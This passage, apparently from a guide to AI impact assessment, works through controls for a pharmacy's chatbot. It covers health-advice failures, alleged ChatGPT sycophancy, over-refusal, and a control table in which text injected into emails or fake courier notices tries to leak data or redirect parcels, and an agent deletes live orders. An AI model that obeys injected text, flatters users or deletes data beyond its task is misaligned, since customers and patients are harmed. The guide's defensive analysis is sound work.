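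The charity's chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, told TheWrap that "this was not how the chatbot was programmed", and that the contractor had agreed to run it without any generative AI. The charity blamed "bad actors" who had tricked the chatbot. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) instead attributes the weight-loss advice to AI capabilities added after researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Some users may well have been testing its limits, but telling an eating-disorder chatbot that one has an eating disorder is ordinary use.

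If the later addition was the cause, a change of that kind should prompt a new impact assessment. The charity had arguably also misused the tool, because once it had closed the helpline, people who were already ill were bound to use a chatbot designed for prevention.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)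 reports that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. The claims rest on consumer protection law, but the states also say that OpenAI could have foreseen the harms.

OpenAI replied that it has "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, such as parental controls and break reminders. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before that release, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer. Parental controls are at best a partial answer, because they don't protect adults from bad medical advice.

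Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a private suit filed in July, alleges that a man asked ChatGPT-4o whether he should go to hospital about tenderness in his groin, and that the model attributed it to his long-standing gut and pelvic problems, "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a medical emergency. If the account is accurate, the earlier conversation made the answer worse by supplying a harmless explanation for a new symptom.

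These are allegations, but they also show a limit of the term "misuse". People use ChatGPT for almost everything, and the more broadly its provider defines its intended purpose, the harder it is to blame harm on users for using it for other purposes.

### What happens when people use the model

Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute ran a randomised trial to test whether language models, which do well on medical exams, help people make better decisions. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Then 1,298 people in Britain worked through them, some with a model and others with their usual sources, such as a search engine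 or the National Health Service website.

| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. This doesn't show that the models made things worse, but it is a very poor result given that they scored 94.9% on their own.

In about 30 conversations the researchers studied closely, people often left out facts or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. One participant with symptoms of a brain bleed wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

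When researchers test a model alone, they give it a complete description written by a doctor. A patient has to decide what to mention and work out what the answer means for her. Suppose that patients mention the decisive fact 70% of the time, the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, and patients follow a correct answer 80% of the time. If the right outcome requires all three steps to succeed, it occurs in about 53% of cases (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80). A perfect model would raise this only to 56%, whereas getting 90% of patients to mention the decisive fact would raise it to 68%. A supplier who reports only the model's 95% accuracy omits the patient's steps, where most of the harm arises.

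The table also shows that the models were much worse at choosing an action than at naming a condition, even when tested without people. The action is what helps or harms the patient, so a test that scores only diagnoses is a poor measure of safety.

All three models date from 2024. Newer ones are much better but still give many dangerous answers on benchmarks. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a study in which physicians judged models' advice on 100 clinical cases. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 24.5% of answers could have caused severe harm, with GPT-5.5 having the lowest rate. The study measured potential harm, again without involving patients.

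Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested how models respond when a patient's first message is vague. In July 2026 they gave three current models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the opening lines of four scripted conversations. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any question. In one script, the patient first reported vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later disclosed diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which can be an emergency. None of the models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply, so a patient who closed the chat at that point would have left without disclosing either.

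Hua and colleagues point out that early advice isn't always unsafe, and the models did correct eight of nine dangerous plans once the patient had stated them. The test was also small, with four scripts each run once per model and condition. Still, the results suggest that newer models don't find out enough from patients to make full use of what they know.

Newer trials with real people address other questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google assistant with 802 US adults preparing for a medical appointment. The assistant helped, but the participants had already decided to see a professional, and people in the Oxford trial went wrong in deciding whether to do so. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial that compares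 AI with ordinary internet search, is closer to the Oxford design and much larger, with 6,360 participants. It ended in July 2025. Until a trial repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, it is sensible for an assessment to assume that the gap has narrowed by an unknown amount.

### Whether a disclaimer shifts responsibility to the user

Many organisations deal with all this by adding a line such as "AI can make mistakes". The argument that this makes the user responsible has four premises:

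1. The organisation warns users that answers may be wrong and that they should check them.
2. Users notice the warning and understand it.
3. They can check an answer before they act on it.
4. Someone who could have checked, and didn't, is responsible for the harm that follows.

The first premise is usually true, though advertising can undermine it. If the pharmacy promotes "answers about your medicines, day or night", a small warning under the chat window not to rely on those answers is hard to take seriously.

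Zhou and colleagues' experiment is relevant to the next two. They showed 500 US adults the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a set of cards that described particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 with the standard line and 2.73 after the cards, and it fell further when the cards were specifically about health. So the standard line leaves people with more trust than they have once they understand the risks. Every participant in the comparison got some warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard line has any effect.

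The cards didn't make people any more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 after the cards and 3.97 with the standard line, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so the better-informed group might still have caught more wrong answers. But the result casts doubt on the third premise. Most patients ask because they lack the knowledge to judge the answer. A defender of disclaimers can fairly reply that a patient with a question about vitamins can ring the pharmacist in the morning, but that reply is much weaker for a patient who has missed a heart tablet and is asking at midnight.

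The fourth premise depends on responsibility passing entirely from one party to the other, when both can share it. It also leaves out people who never saw the warning, such as the child whose father read the dose. The decision in Moffatt's case counts somewhat against the premise, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should double-check a company's own information. But Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't settle what legal effect a clear, well-placed disclaimer would have.

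For an impact assessment, whether a disclaimer would hold up in court matters less than whether it prevents harm. It counts as a control only as far as it changes what people do, and a specific warning at the right moment is more likely to do that. For example, when the assistant gives a dose, it could say that it doesn't know what else the customer takes and name the ingredient to look for on other packets.

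### Controls on advice

The pharmacy can limit which questions the assistant answers. It's safer to list the permitted topics, such as storage and missed doses, than the forbidden ones, because people can describe a symptom in too many ways to list. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of GPT-5.5 and two other models on respiratory questions, suggests which topics to permit. The models answered many questions well but made major safety errors in acute cases. The paper concludes that they may suit some low-risk education but shouldn't decide by themselves on emergency care or medication changes.

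Even a narrow assistant can give advice that is wrong for a particular person, so it also has to ask about that person before it answers. Hua and colleagues reran their scripts with a short general instruction to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. The number of first replies with premature home-care advice fell from 9 in 12 to none, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines at the start. The pharmacy could therefore use ordinary software to ask a few fixed questions (age, pregnancy, other medicines, allergies) before the assistant gives any answer about a dose. Extra questions may put some people off. In the Google trial, about 42% of conversations ended before the preparation was complete, but the share was almost the same for the structured assistant as for a plain chatbot on the same model, so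 the structure doesn't seem to have driven people away.

The trial also shows that structure made the assistant more useful but not measurably safer. Clinicians rated the structured assistant's preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of the completed conversations they reviewed, compared with 50.6% for the plain chatbot, and gave both high safety ratings. Tan and colleagues all work for Google, which built both versions.

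Assistants that answer from approved sources, such as the manufacturers' leaflets, are less likely to invent facts, but they still make errors. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, a review, found that one such system was more reliable than a general chatbot but still left things out and contradicted itself. A stricter approach confines the assistant to a decision chart. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes an assistant that selects one of 100 charts from the American Medical Association and follows it question by question. It moved through the charts correctly 99.1% of the time, but in 4.7% of cases the right chart wasn't among its top three, so it could follow the wrong chart correctly and still give bad advice. The conversations were also simulated, so they didn't test what happens when a patient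 forgets to mention something important, such as taking insulin.

Referring a patient to a professional works if one is available. When every answer tells the patient to see her doctor, the advice becomes another disclaimer that people learn to skip. A useful referral puts the question in the pharmacist's queue with a summary and tells the patient when to expect a reply. Of the 12 conversations that Hua and colleagues scripted, 10 contained such a summary with the instruction and none did without it. Some model developers already expect professional involvement. Anthropic told The Nightly that its usage policy classes diagnosis and patient care as high-risk and requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted content. A software company that builds on Anthropic's model should check whether its medicine answers fall under that policy before promising a pharmacy that the answers need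 no staff involvement.

Crisis handling covers messages about an overdose, suicidal thoughts or a severe reaction. The pharmacy should answer these with fixed text that includes the emergency number, and alert a person immediately, because generated replies may vary and a queued message may wait hours. The hard part is recognising such messages. In Hua and colleagues' test, all three models immediately gave emergency warnings for "chest hurt", but a sore leg that later looked like a possible blood clot got advice on muscle strain. Tests should therefore focus on dangerous messages that sound harmless. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) measures how often chatbots underrate an emergency when one message contains every relevant fact. This is a useful minimum test, but people in a crisis seldom write such complete messages.

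Of the controls here, only tests with real users cover everything from the patient's first words to what she does. The pharmacy could give volunteers a written scenario, let them consult the assistant in their own words, and record what they would do next, then compare them with a second group that has only the leaflet. With about 30 volunteers, there is a 95% chance of seeing a misunderstanding that affects one person in ten at least once. For one that affects one in a hundred, it would take about 300. Small tests can therefore miss rare problems, which the pharmacy has to look for in records of actual use.

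Those records include complaints, which help only if somebody takes them seriously. The eating-disorder charity at first dismissed an advocate's claims about Tessa and later deleted its denial, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. But patients complain only about answers they know to be bad. In the Google trial, participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings, so a patient's satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice. A pharmacist should also read a random sample of answers each week, including some that nobody complained about.

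### The harm of refusing too much

Any of these controls can be set so strictly that the assistant answers almost nothing. It would then give very little bad advice, but patients who needed help would have to find it elsewhere. Some would wait for the pharmacist, while others would guess or ask a general chatbot that has no access to their prescription.

Suppose 1,000 patients a month ask a pharmacy's AI assistant about medicines at night. If it answers them all and 1% of the answers cause harm, 10 patients are harmed. If it refuses them all, perhaps 800 wait until morning and 200 decide for themselves. If 8% of those 200 make a harmful mistake, 16 are harmed, not counting anyone harmed by waiting. Now suppose the pharmacy shares a night telephone line with other shops, so that only 50 patients decide for themselves. At the same error rate, 4 are harmed, and refusing becomes the safer policy.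 How much an assistant should refuse therefore depends largely on what other help patients can get at that hour.

Sending everyone to a doctor is also excessively cautious. *CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. Making such a tool more cautious in every case would reduce the first figure and raise the second. To reduce both, the tool has to get better at telling the cases apart, for instance by asking more questions.

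The size of those errors is in dispute. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of them to the test, which forced the chatbot to choose among four lettered options. More natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and the models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in every trial. The result is reassuring for that emergency, but a gain of 6.4 points would close only a small part of a 50-point gap.

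When an assistant refuses to advise patients, they also lose the benefits of good advice. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which a specialised symptom checker left patients less uncertain and led them to use health services more appropriately. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health, wants controlled trials before release to make sure that the benefits outweigh the harms (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026). Such trials should track what happens to the people the assistant turns away. The pharmacy can do this on a small scale by checking how many of the patients the assistant refers to the pharmacist get an answer, and how long they wait.

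## Matching controls to misuses: a worked assessment

The pharmacy now has more possible controls than it can afford, and some of them work against each other. For example, fixed questions make advice about doses safer but may put some patients off. Product-safety rules offer an order of preference, in which designers first try to remove the danger, then protect people from what is left, and rely on information and training last.

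### Design first, information last

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information about the system and, where appropriate, training. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, finds no order of priority in these requirements and attributes the ranking to the European standard. That reading seems slightly too strict, because Article 9(5) puts design ahead of added controls by reserving them for risks that design can't eliminate, although it doesn't put information last.

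The draft standard *AI Risk Management* contains a full "hierarchy of risk control". According to VDE, its stages are inherently safe design, protective measures, and user information and training. The draft has no legal force yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management has come out and that the others are still in development.

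ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which predates AI law, gives the same order and explains why. Measures built into a product are likely to keep working, but even well-designed guards can fail or people can get around them, and users might not follow safety information. Under the guide, a warning therefore can't replace a design change or a guard.

For address changes, the design option is to remove the assistant's address tool and have customers use a form on the website after they log in. The protective option keeps the tool, but the order system holds each change until the customer confirms it. The information option adds a line to the confirmation email asking the customer to check the address. This does little if a thief has redirected the parcel and the customer doesn't open the email until the parcel has gone.

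Language models make the first category, safe design, harder to apply. This assessment groups training a model to resist prompt injection with the guards, because Guide 51 prefers design for its lasting effect, and a trained tendency can fail when an attacker finds new wording. A supplier could still say that such a model is safe by design, and the guide's definition arguably allows this, since it covers any change to a product's "design or operating characteristics".

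An assessment is more useful if it checks whether each control would still work after somebody had completely fooled the model. Withholding a tool from the model or setting a limit in the order system would still work, but training, filters and written instructions might not. David C likewise advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from human customer service. Companies expect customers to mislead their clerks sometimes, so they use fixed systems to limit how much a clerk can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human agent would have in the same job and building those.

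Removing a function can also cause harm. Guide 51 warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates an intolerable new one. If the pharmacy accepts address changes only through the website, the father who doesn't use email may have his heart tablets sent to a flat he has left. He needs a phone line or a representative before the pharmacy removes the tool.

### The control table

The table applies this order to eight misuses of the pharmacy's assistant, two for each of the four main kinds. The ratings and amounts (in pounds) are invented for a busy pharmacy. Each row lists severity, then likelihood, with a reason beside each rating.

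| Who misuses it, and how | Who suffers | Severity and likelihood | Main control | Backup control | What remains | Owner | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger plants text in an email to get a customer's order history | The customer | High: nobody can undo a disclosure. Medium: anyone can write in, and trying costs almost nothing | The order system shows orders only to a logged-in customer, and only her own | Software checks that each order number in a reply belongs to the recipient | A thief who has her password | Software company's security lead | Testers using fresh injections obtain nobody else's order |
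| A thief hides text in a fake courier notice, which a customer forwards, to redirect her parcel | The customer, who misses her tablets | High: some medicines can't wait. Low: she has to forward the notice | The order system holds the change until she confirms it in her account | A text message to the phone on her record before dispatch | Customers who confirm without reading, or too late | Operations manager | Test customers reject false changes |
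| A clerk asks the assistant to clear out old orders, and it deletes current ones | Patients waiting for medicines | High: it affects many patients at once. Low: clerks seldom ask, though agents elsewhere have deleted live data | The assistant's account can't delete orders | A separate copy of the database | Wrong edits to single orders | Software company's lead developer | The order system rejects a deletion sent with the assistant's credentials, and staff can restore the copy |
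| A customer mentions her sister's allergy, and the assistant saves it as her own | The customer, when later advice relies on the note | Medium: most such notes only make advice too cautious. Medium: people often write about relatives | The assistant saves no notes about health | It asks about allergies each time | Patients have to repeat themselves | Software company's product manager | A monthly search finds no health details in saved notes |
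| A customer claims that a parcel he received never came | The pharmacy | Low: about £50 a claim. High: lying is easy and pays | The order system requires the courier's record and limits automatic refunds to £2,000 a day in total | A clerk reviews refunds every working day | A loss of up to £6,000 | Finance manager | Fake claims show what the system pays and how soon the clerk notices |
| A man poses as his former partner to learn her new address | The former partner | Very high: he may be violent. Low: few people have this motive, but those who do know her details | The order system releases no personal data before a login | Replies never include a full address | A man who can still use her phone | Pharmacy's data protection lead | Staff who play the man, with her date of birth and old address, learn nothing |
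| A patient asks about a dose without mentioning another medicine | The patient | High: she may take an overdose. High: people often leave facts out | Software asks fixed questions before any answer about doses | A pharmacist takes over if an answer raises a concern | Patients who answer wrongly | Lead pharmacist | Volunteers given written scenarios choose a safe action |
| A patient describes an emergency in mild words and asks for home treatment | The patient | Very high: he may die. Low: few emails concern emergencies | Fixed emergency text and an immediate alert to a person | The emergency number in every answer about symptoms | Messages that sound harmless | Lead pharmacist | The assistant recognises mildly worded emergencies written by pharmacists |

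The main controls in the first six rows would still work if the model had been fooled, because they depend on the order system or on something the assistant doesn't have. In the last two rows, software can prompt users about other medicines, but the model still writes the answer and usually also has to recognise that a "bit of a tight chest" is urgent. The pharmacy should therefore expect most of its remaining risk to patients to come from advice, and allocate its testing time accordingly.

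Each row has one owner, who should be able to change the control. The lead pharmacist would be a poor owner for the login check because the software company runs it and she couldn't fix it. A committee is also a poor owner because each member can assume that another has looked at the results.

### One event in two records

Suppose a thief takes over a customer's account, changes her delivery address and later claims a refund for the parcel. The pharmacy loses the price of the order, and whoever opens the parcel learns which medicine she takes.

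The first loss belongs in the pharmacy's enterprise risk register, measured in pounds and owned by the finance manager, and the second belongs in the impact assessment. If the pharmacy kept only the register, the whole event would look like a £40 loss, and nobody would spend much to prevent it. Without the register, though, the finance manager might not notice that the same card had received nine refunds.

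An ordinary false claim about a parcel belongs mainly in the register, but it still deserves a row in the table because the refund tool is part of the same workflow and the same thief may try both. The register entry and the table row should refer to each other, so that a change made for one reason doesn't weaken a control that exists for the other. For example, a finance manager who wants faster refunds should learn that the delay also gives customers time to report a false address.

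### A maximum loss, in numbers

Suppose the order system allows no more than £2,000 in automatic refunds in any 24 hours, counting all customers together. A clerk notices any fraud within three days and stops further payments. Then:

maximum loss = £2,000 × 3 = £6,000

The order system applies the same limit regardless of why the assistant acts, whether a customer lied, a stranger injected text, or the assistant misread a courier's notice. An assessor can therefore calculate the possible loss without predicting the attack.

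The calculation depends on several conditions. If the limit resets at midnight, three full days can span four dates, and the maximum rises to £8,000. The clerk's three days cover an ordinary weekend but not a bank holiday. Store credits and free replacements have to count towards the limit, or a fraudster can ask for those instead. The assistant must also have no way to change the limit. The software enforces the £2,000 limit, and a developer can test it in an afternoon, but the three days depend on a person doing a dull job every morning. The pharmacy can test that with fake claims.

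The next table compares the limit with a filter that tries to recognise fraudulent messages. It shows the average result of each for fraudulent claims of £50 each over three days. The limit's figures assume that the claims arrive evenly and that honest refunds use none of the allowance.

| Fraudulent claims | Loss if a filter stops 95% | Loss if a filter stops 80% | Loss with the limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
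| 100 | £250 | £1,000 | £5,000 |
| 1,000 | £2,500 | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| 10,000 | £25,000 | £100,000 | £6,000 |

The filter is much better against a small fraud, which the limit hardly affects. But its benefit depends on a detection rate that the pharmacy doesn't know, because the supplier tested the filter on past attacks and next month's fraudsters will choose their own wording. OpenAI reports that filters of this kind usually miss fully developed injection attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The fraudsters also choose how many claims to send, so the filter doesn't cap the total loss. It makes sense to use both, the filter to reduce ordinary losses and the limit to cap the loss in a month when the filter fails.

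The limit should be high enough to cover refunds to honest customers. If the pharmacy normally pays 400 automatic refunds a month, averaging £30, it pays about £400 a day. A limit of £2,000 is well above that, but £1,000 would probably be enough and would halve the maximum loss. Refunding a whole faulty batch could exceed the limit, but staff can handle those refunds separately.

The same calculation works less well for privacy. If the assistant's account can open at most 500 customers' records a day, and somebody notices a leak within three days, the leak can affect no more than 1,500 people. A maximum is useful only if the organisation could accept it, and this one is hardly acceptable. For order histories, the pharmacy needs the stricter rule in the table, which opens each customer's records only to that customer.

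### Controls that cover several misuses

The refund limit protects against one consequence, whatever the cause, while a filter for injected text addresses one cause that could have many consequences, from a leaked order to a redirected parcel. Controls like the refund limit are usually a better place to start, because the pharmacy knows what its assistant can do much better than it knows what strangers will try.

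The login is the most widely useful control in the table. It prevents a stranger from seeing order histories and a former partner from seeing an address, and it lets the order system rely on a customer's confirmation of an address change. A pharmacist available to answer questions helps with both advice rows. Separating read access from write access, as Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* recommends, would help against several kinds of mistake and attack, because an assistant that only needs to look up an order could not change it. The fixed questions about other medicines help only with the row on doses, but they are worth having because that row combines high severity with high likelihood.

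If a software update breaks the login check, the three rows that share it lose their protection on the same day, much as one faulty address check exposed thousands of Instagram accounts. The backup should therefore depend on something other than the login check. If the main control stops 95% of attempts and the backup stops 80% of the rest, 1% get through. But if both rely on a code sent to the same phone, a man who has that phone passes both, so the backup in his row keeps full addresses out of replies.

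### Deciding whether the rest is acceptable

The "what remains" column lists residual risk. Article 9(5) requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system to be acceptable. An assessor who works row by row can easily forget the second requirement. Seven of the eight rows describe hazards that can harm a patient. If each has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in a year, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. Seven people might each sign off one of these small risks without anyone agreeing to the combined risk.

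The Act doesn't explain what "acceptable" means. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the software and compliance teams of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the legal requirements into guiding questions. For Article 9(5), the questions include how the provider defines acceptable residual risk and why it chose a particular measure. Their toolkit is for recruitment systems and has not yet been evaluated empirically, but these two questions also suit the pharmacy.

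The first question should be answered before the test results are in. Otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the assistant achieved. The lead pharmacist might write in March that she will accept the dose row if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of patients would choose a dangerous action. A trial with about 300 volunteers and no dangerous choices would meet that standard. Because the standard is already written down, she can't quietly change it to 2% if two volunteers choose an overdose.

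Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the current values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, suitability for the purpose, and cost-effectiveness. The pharmacy can weigh these factors, but the guide gives it no numeric threshold. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* confirms that the Act doesn't set one either for intangible harms such as lost privacy. The pharmacy could sensibly compare the assistant with the service that patients would otherwise get. If telephone clerks give out an address to an impostor once in 200 calls, an assistant that never does so before a login is an improvement, although it still can't stop a man who has his former partner's phone.

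People who bear the risk should have a say in this. The draft standard describes consultation as seeking views before a decision, and allows "proxies", such as advocacy groups and legal representatives, to speak for people the system is likely to affect. A domestic violence charity would probably spot the problem with the phone sooner than a software developer. It might suggest letting a customer mark her account so that the assistant won't discuss it and passes every request to trained staff.

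The person who accepts a risk should sign the "what remains" column rather than the list of controls. David C wants the owners of prompt injection risk to know that some of it will remain. A manager who signs under "login required" may think the problem is solved, so the line above her signature should state the remaining risk, such as "a thief who has a customer's password can read that customer's order history". The signature should also have an expiry date.

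### When to drop a function

VDE's article states that a provider may not put a high-risk system on the market if its overall residual risk is unacceptable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* similarly argues against deploying a high-risk system whose risk even state-of-the-art measures can't make acceptable. Removing one function is often enough to make the risk acceptable, without giving up the whole assistant.

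A function should be removed if its worst use is intolerable and every control on it depends on the model or a tired person noticing that something is wrong. One example is letting the assistant replace the phone number on an account, because a single successful attempt at misuse defeats the login, which is the most useful control in the table. Staff should handle these requests instead.

Other functions add too little to justify keeping them. Suppose 300 customers a month change their address through the assistant, and 280 of them could just as easily use the website form. Removing the address tool would lead to 20 phone calls a month, about one each working day, but no email could then make the assistant redirect a parcel. The pharmacy would struggle to justify keeping the tool. If 200 of the 300 customers couldn't use the form, the confirmation step would seem better.

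Whether to answer medicine questions at night is harder to judge, because refusing is safer only if patients can get better help elsewhere. One compromise is to keep answering them but leave questions about combining medicines to the pharmacist.

### What reopens the assessment

An accepted risk stays accepted only while the facts behind it hold. *prEN 18286*, the European draft on quality management, has separate clauses on changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. At the pharmacy, these events should reopen the table:

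- A new tool. One for repeat prescriptions would need its own row, and the injection rows would need another look, because planted text that could once only distort a reply might now order medicine.
- A new source of text. If customers can attach photographs of their packets, an image can carry hidden instructions. Somebody also has to test whether the assistant misreads "0.5 mg" as "5 mg".
- A new model. The pharmacy should repeat the tests on doses and emergencies, since these controls depend most on the model. The refund limit needs only a quick check, which is another advantage of keeping it outside the model.
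- An incident or near miss, including one at another company. When news came out that Meta's assistant had sent reset links to strangers, any shop with a similar tool could have tested its own address check that afternoon.

The pharmacy may not hear about a change of model unless its contract requires the software company to report it, and the software company may have the same problem with the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues describe how the firm responsible for a finished system can struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. Running a fixed set of test messages every week gives some protection, because a sudden change in the answers probably means that something upstream has changed.

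An acceptable risk can become unacceptable even without any of these events. Guide 51 calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. If the price of a reliable way to confirm address changes falls from £20,000 to almost nothing over two years, a yearly review would show that cost no longer justifies doing without it.

### Whether the ratings are guesswork

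Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the scores and colour the result red, amber or green. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had rigorously tested whether such matrices improve decisions. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, collects 24 problems with them. A basic one is that the scores only give a ranking. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two scores has no clear meaning.

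Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which a matrix ranks two risks in the wrong order. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military matrix would arguably rate both as frequent, then give the first a medium risk, because each spill is negligible, and the second a high one. The pharmacy could make the same mistake by worrying about one £300 fraud a month and ignoring forty false claims of £20, which cost £800.

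Krisper's remedy is to abandon matrices and estimate real quantities, with ranges to show the uncertainty. His research group is developing a tool for this, but the argument doesn't depend on it and is clearly right for refunds. His method is much harder to apply to a woman whose former partner finds her. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, suggest that assessors can still rank harms to rights by severity without putting a price on them. They also argue that the Act implies looking at severity first, since multiplying severity by likelihood can make an extreme but unlikely harm look minor. This is a good rule for patients, as long as the assessor also adds up small harms that happen often.

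Likelihood also depends on what the assessor counts. If one reply in 100,000 seriously harms a patient, a pharmacy that answers 10,000 emails a month sends 120,000 replies a year and has about a 70% chance of causing at least one serious harm in that year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability under several interpretations. At a minimum, each entry should state whether its likelihood is per message or per year.

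The same paper warns of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses the interpretation that suits it. A company that collects little data will observe few harms, and may then report a probability of zero. A fairly simple defence is to record the highest rate consistent with the data. With no dangerous answers in a random sample of 10, that rate is about 26% at the 95% confidence level. With none in 300, it is about 1%, so a company that finds no dangerous answers can report a lower rate if it tests more of them.

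The ratings in the pharmacy's table are still judgements, and "medium" is no more precise than a 3, but the reason beside each rating lets people challenge it usefully, which they couldn't do with a number alone. For example, a clerk can point out that customers forward courier notices all the time, so "low" is wrong. The software company Wolters Kluwer similarly thinks that, in industrial safety, time spent choosing between a 3 and a 4 would be better spent on accident scenarios and on checking the critical controls. An assessor who can't decide between two ratings should find out whether the choice would change the control, since often it wouldn't.

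### Whether the table becomes paperwork

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes a cautionary example from medical device regulation. In 2010, the European Commission objected to a risk standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The revised rule required them to reduce every risk as far as possible, without regard to economics. The bodies that certify devices reported that they were unsure where to stop. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic reasoning in a separate document, so the official file no longer contained the real reasons for some decisions.

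The pharmacy could misuse its two records, the impact assessment and the risk register, in the same way. If it rejects a phone confirmation step because of the cost, that reason belongs in the impact assessment, where the people reviewing patients' safety can challenge it. Moving the reason to the risk register would make the assessment look better but leave its readers less informed.

Legal duties can add to the paperwork. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time. The pharmacy has more freedom because its assistant is probably not high-risk. It can leave out any column that nobody uses, though starting with the last one would be a mistake.

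The evidence column does the most to prevent the table from overstating how well controls work. The draft European standard defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, which can come from observation, measurement or test. "The order system rejected a deletion sent with the assistant's credentials on 3 March" is evidence about the control because it reports a test that could have failed, whereas "The supplier has a security policy" is evidence only that a policy exists. A row without such a test should count as having no working control until somebody runs one.

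It also helps to record what the assessment has changed. If the pharmacy has filled in the table for two years and never removed a tool, lowered a limit or delayed a release because of it, people are probably filling it in after they have made the decisions, although the assistant may have been unusually well designed from the start.
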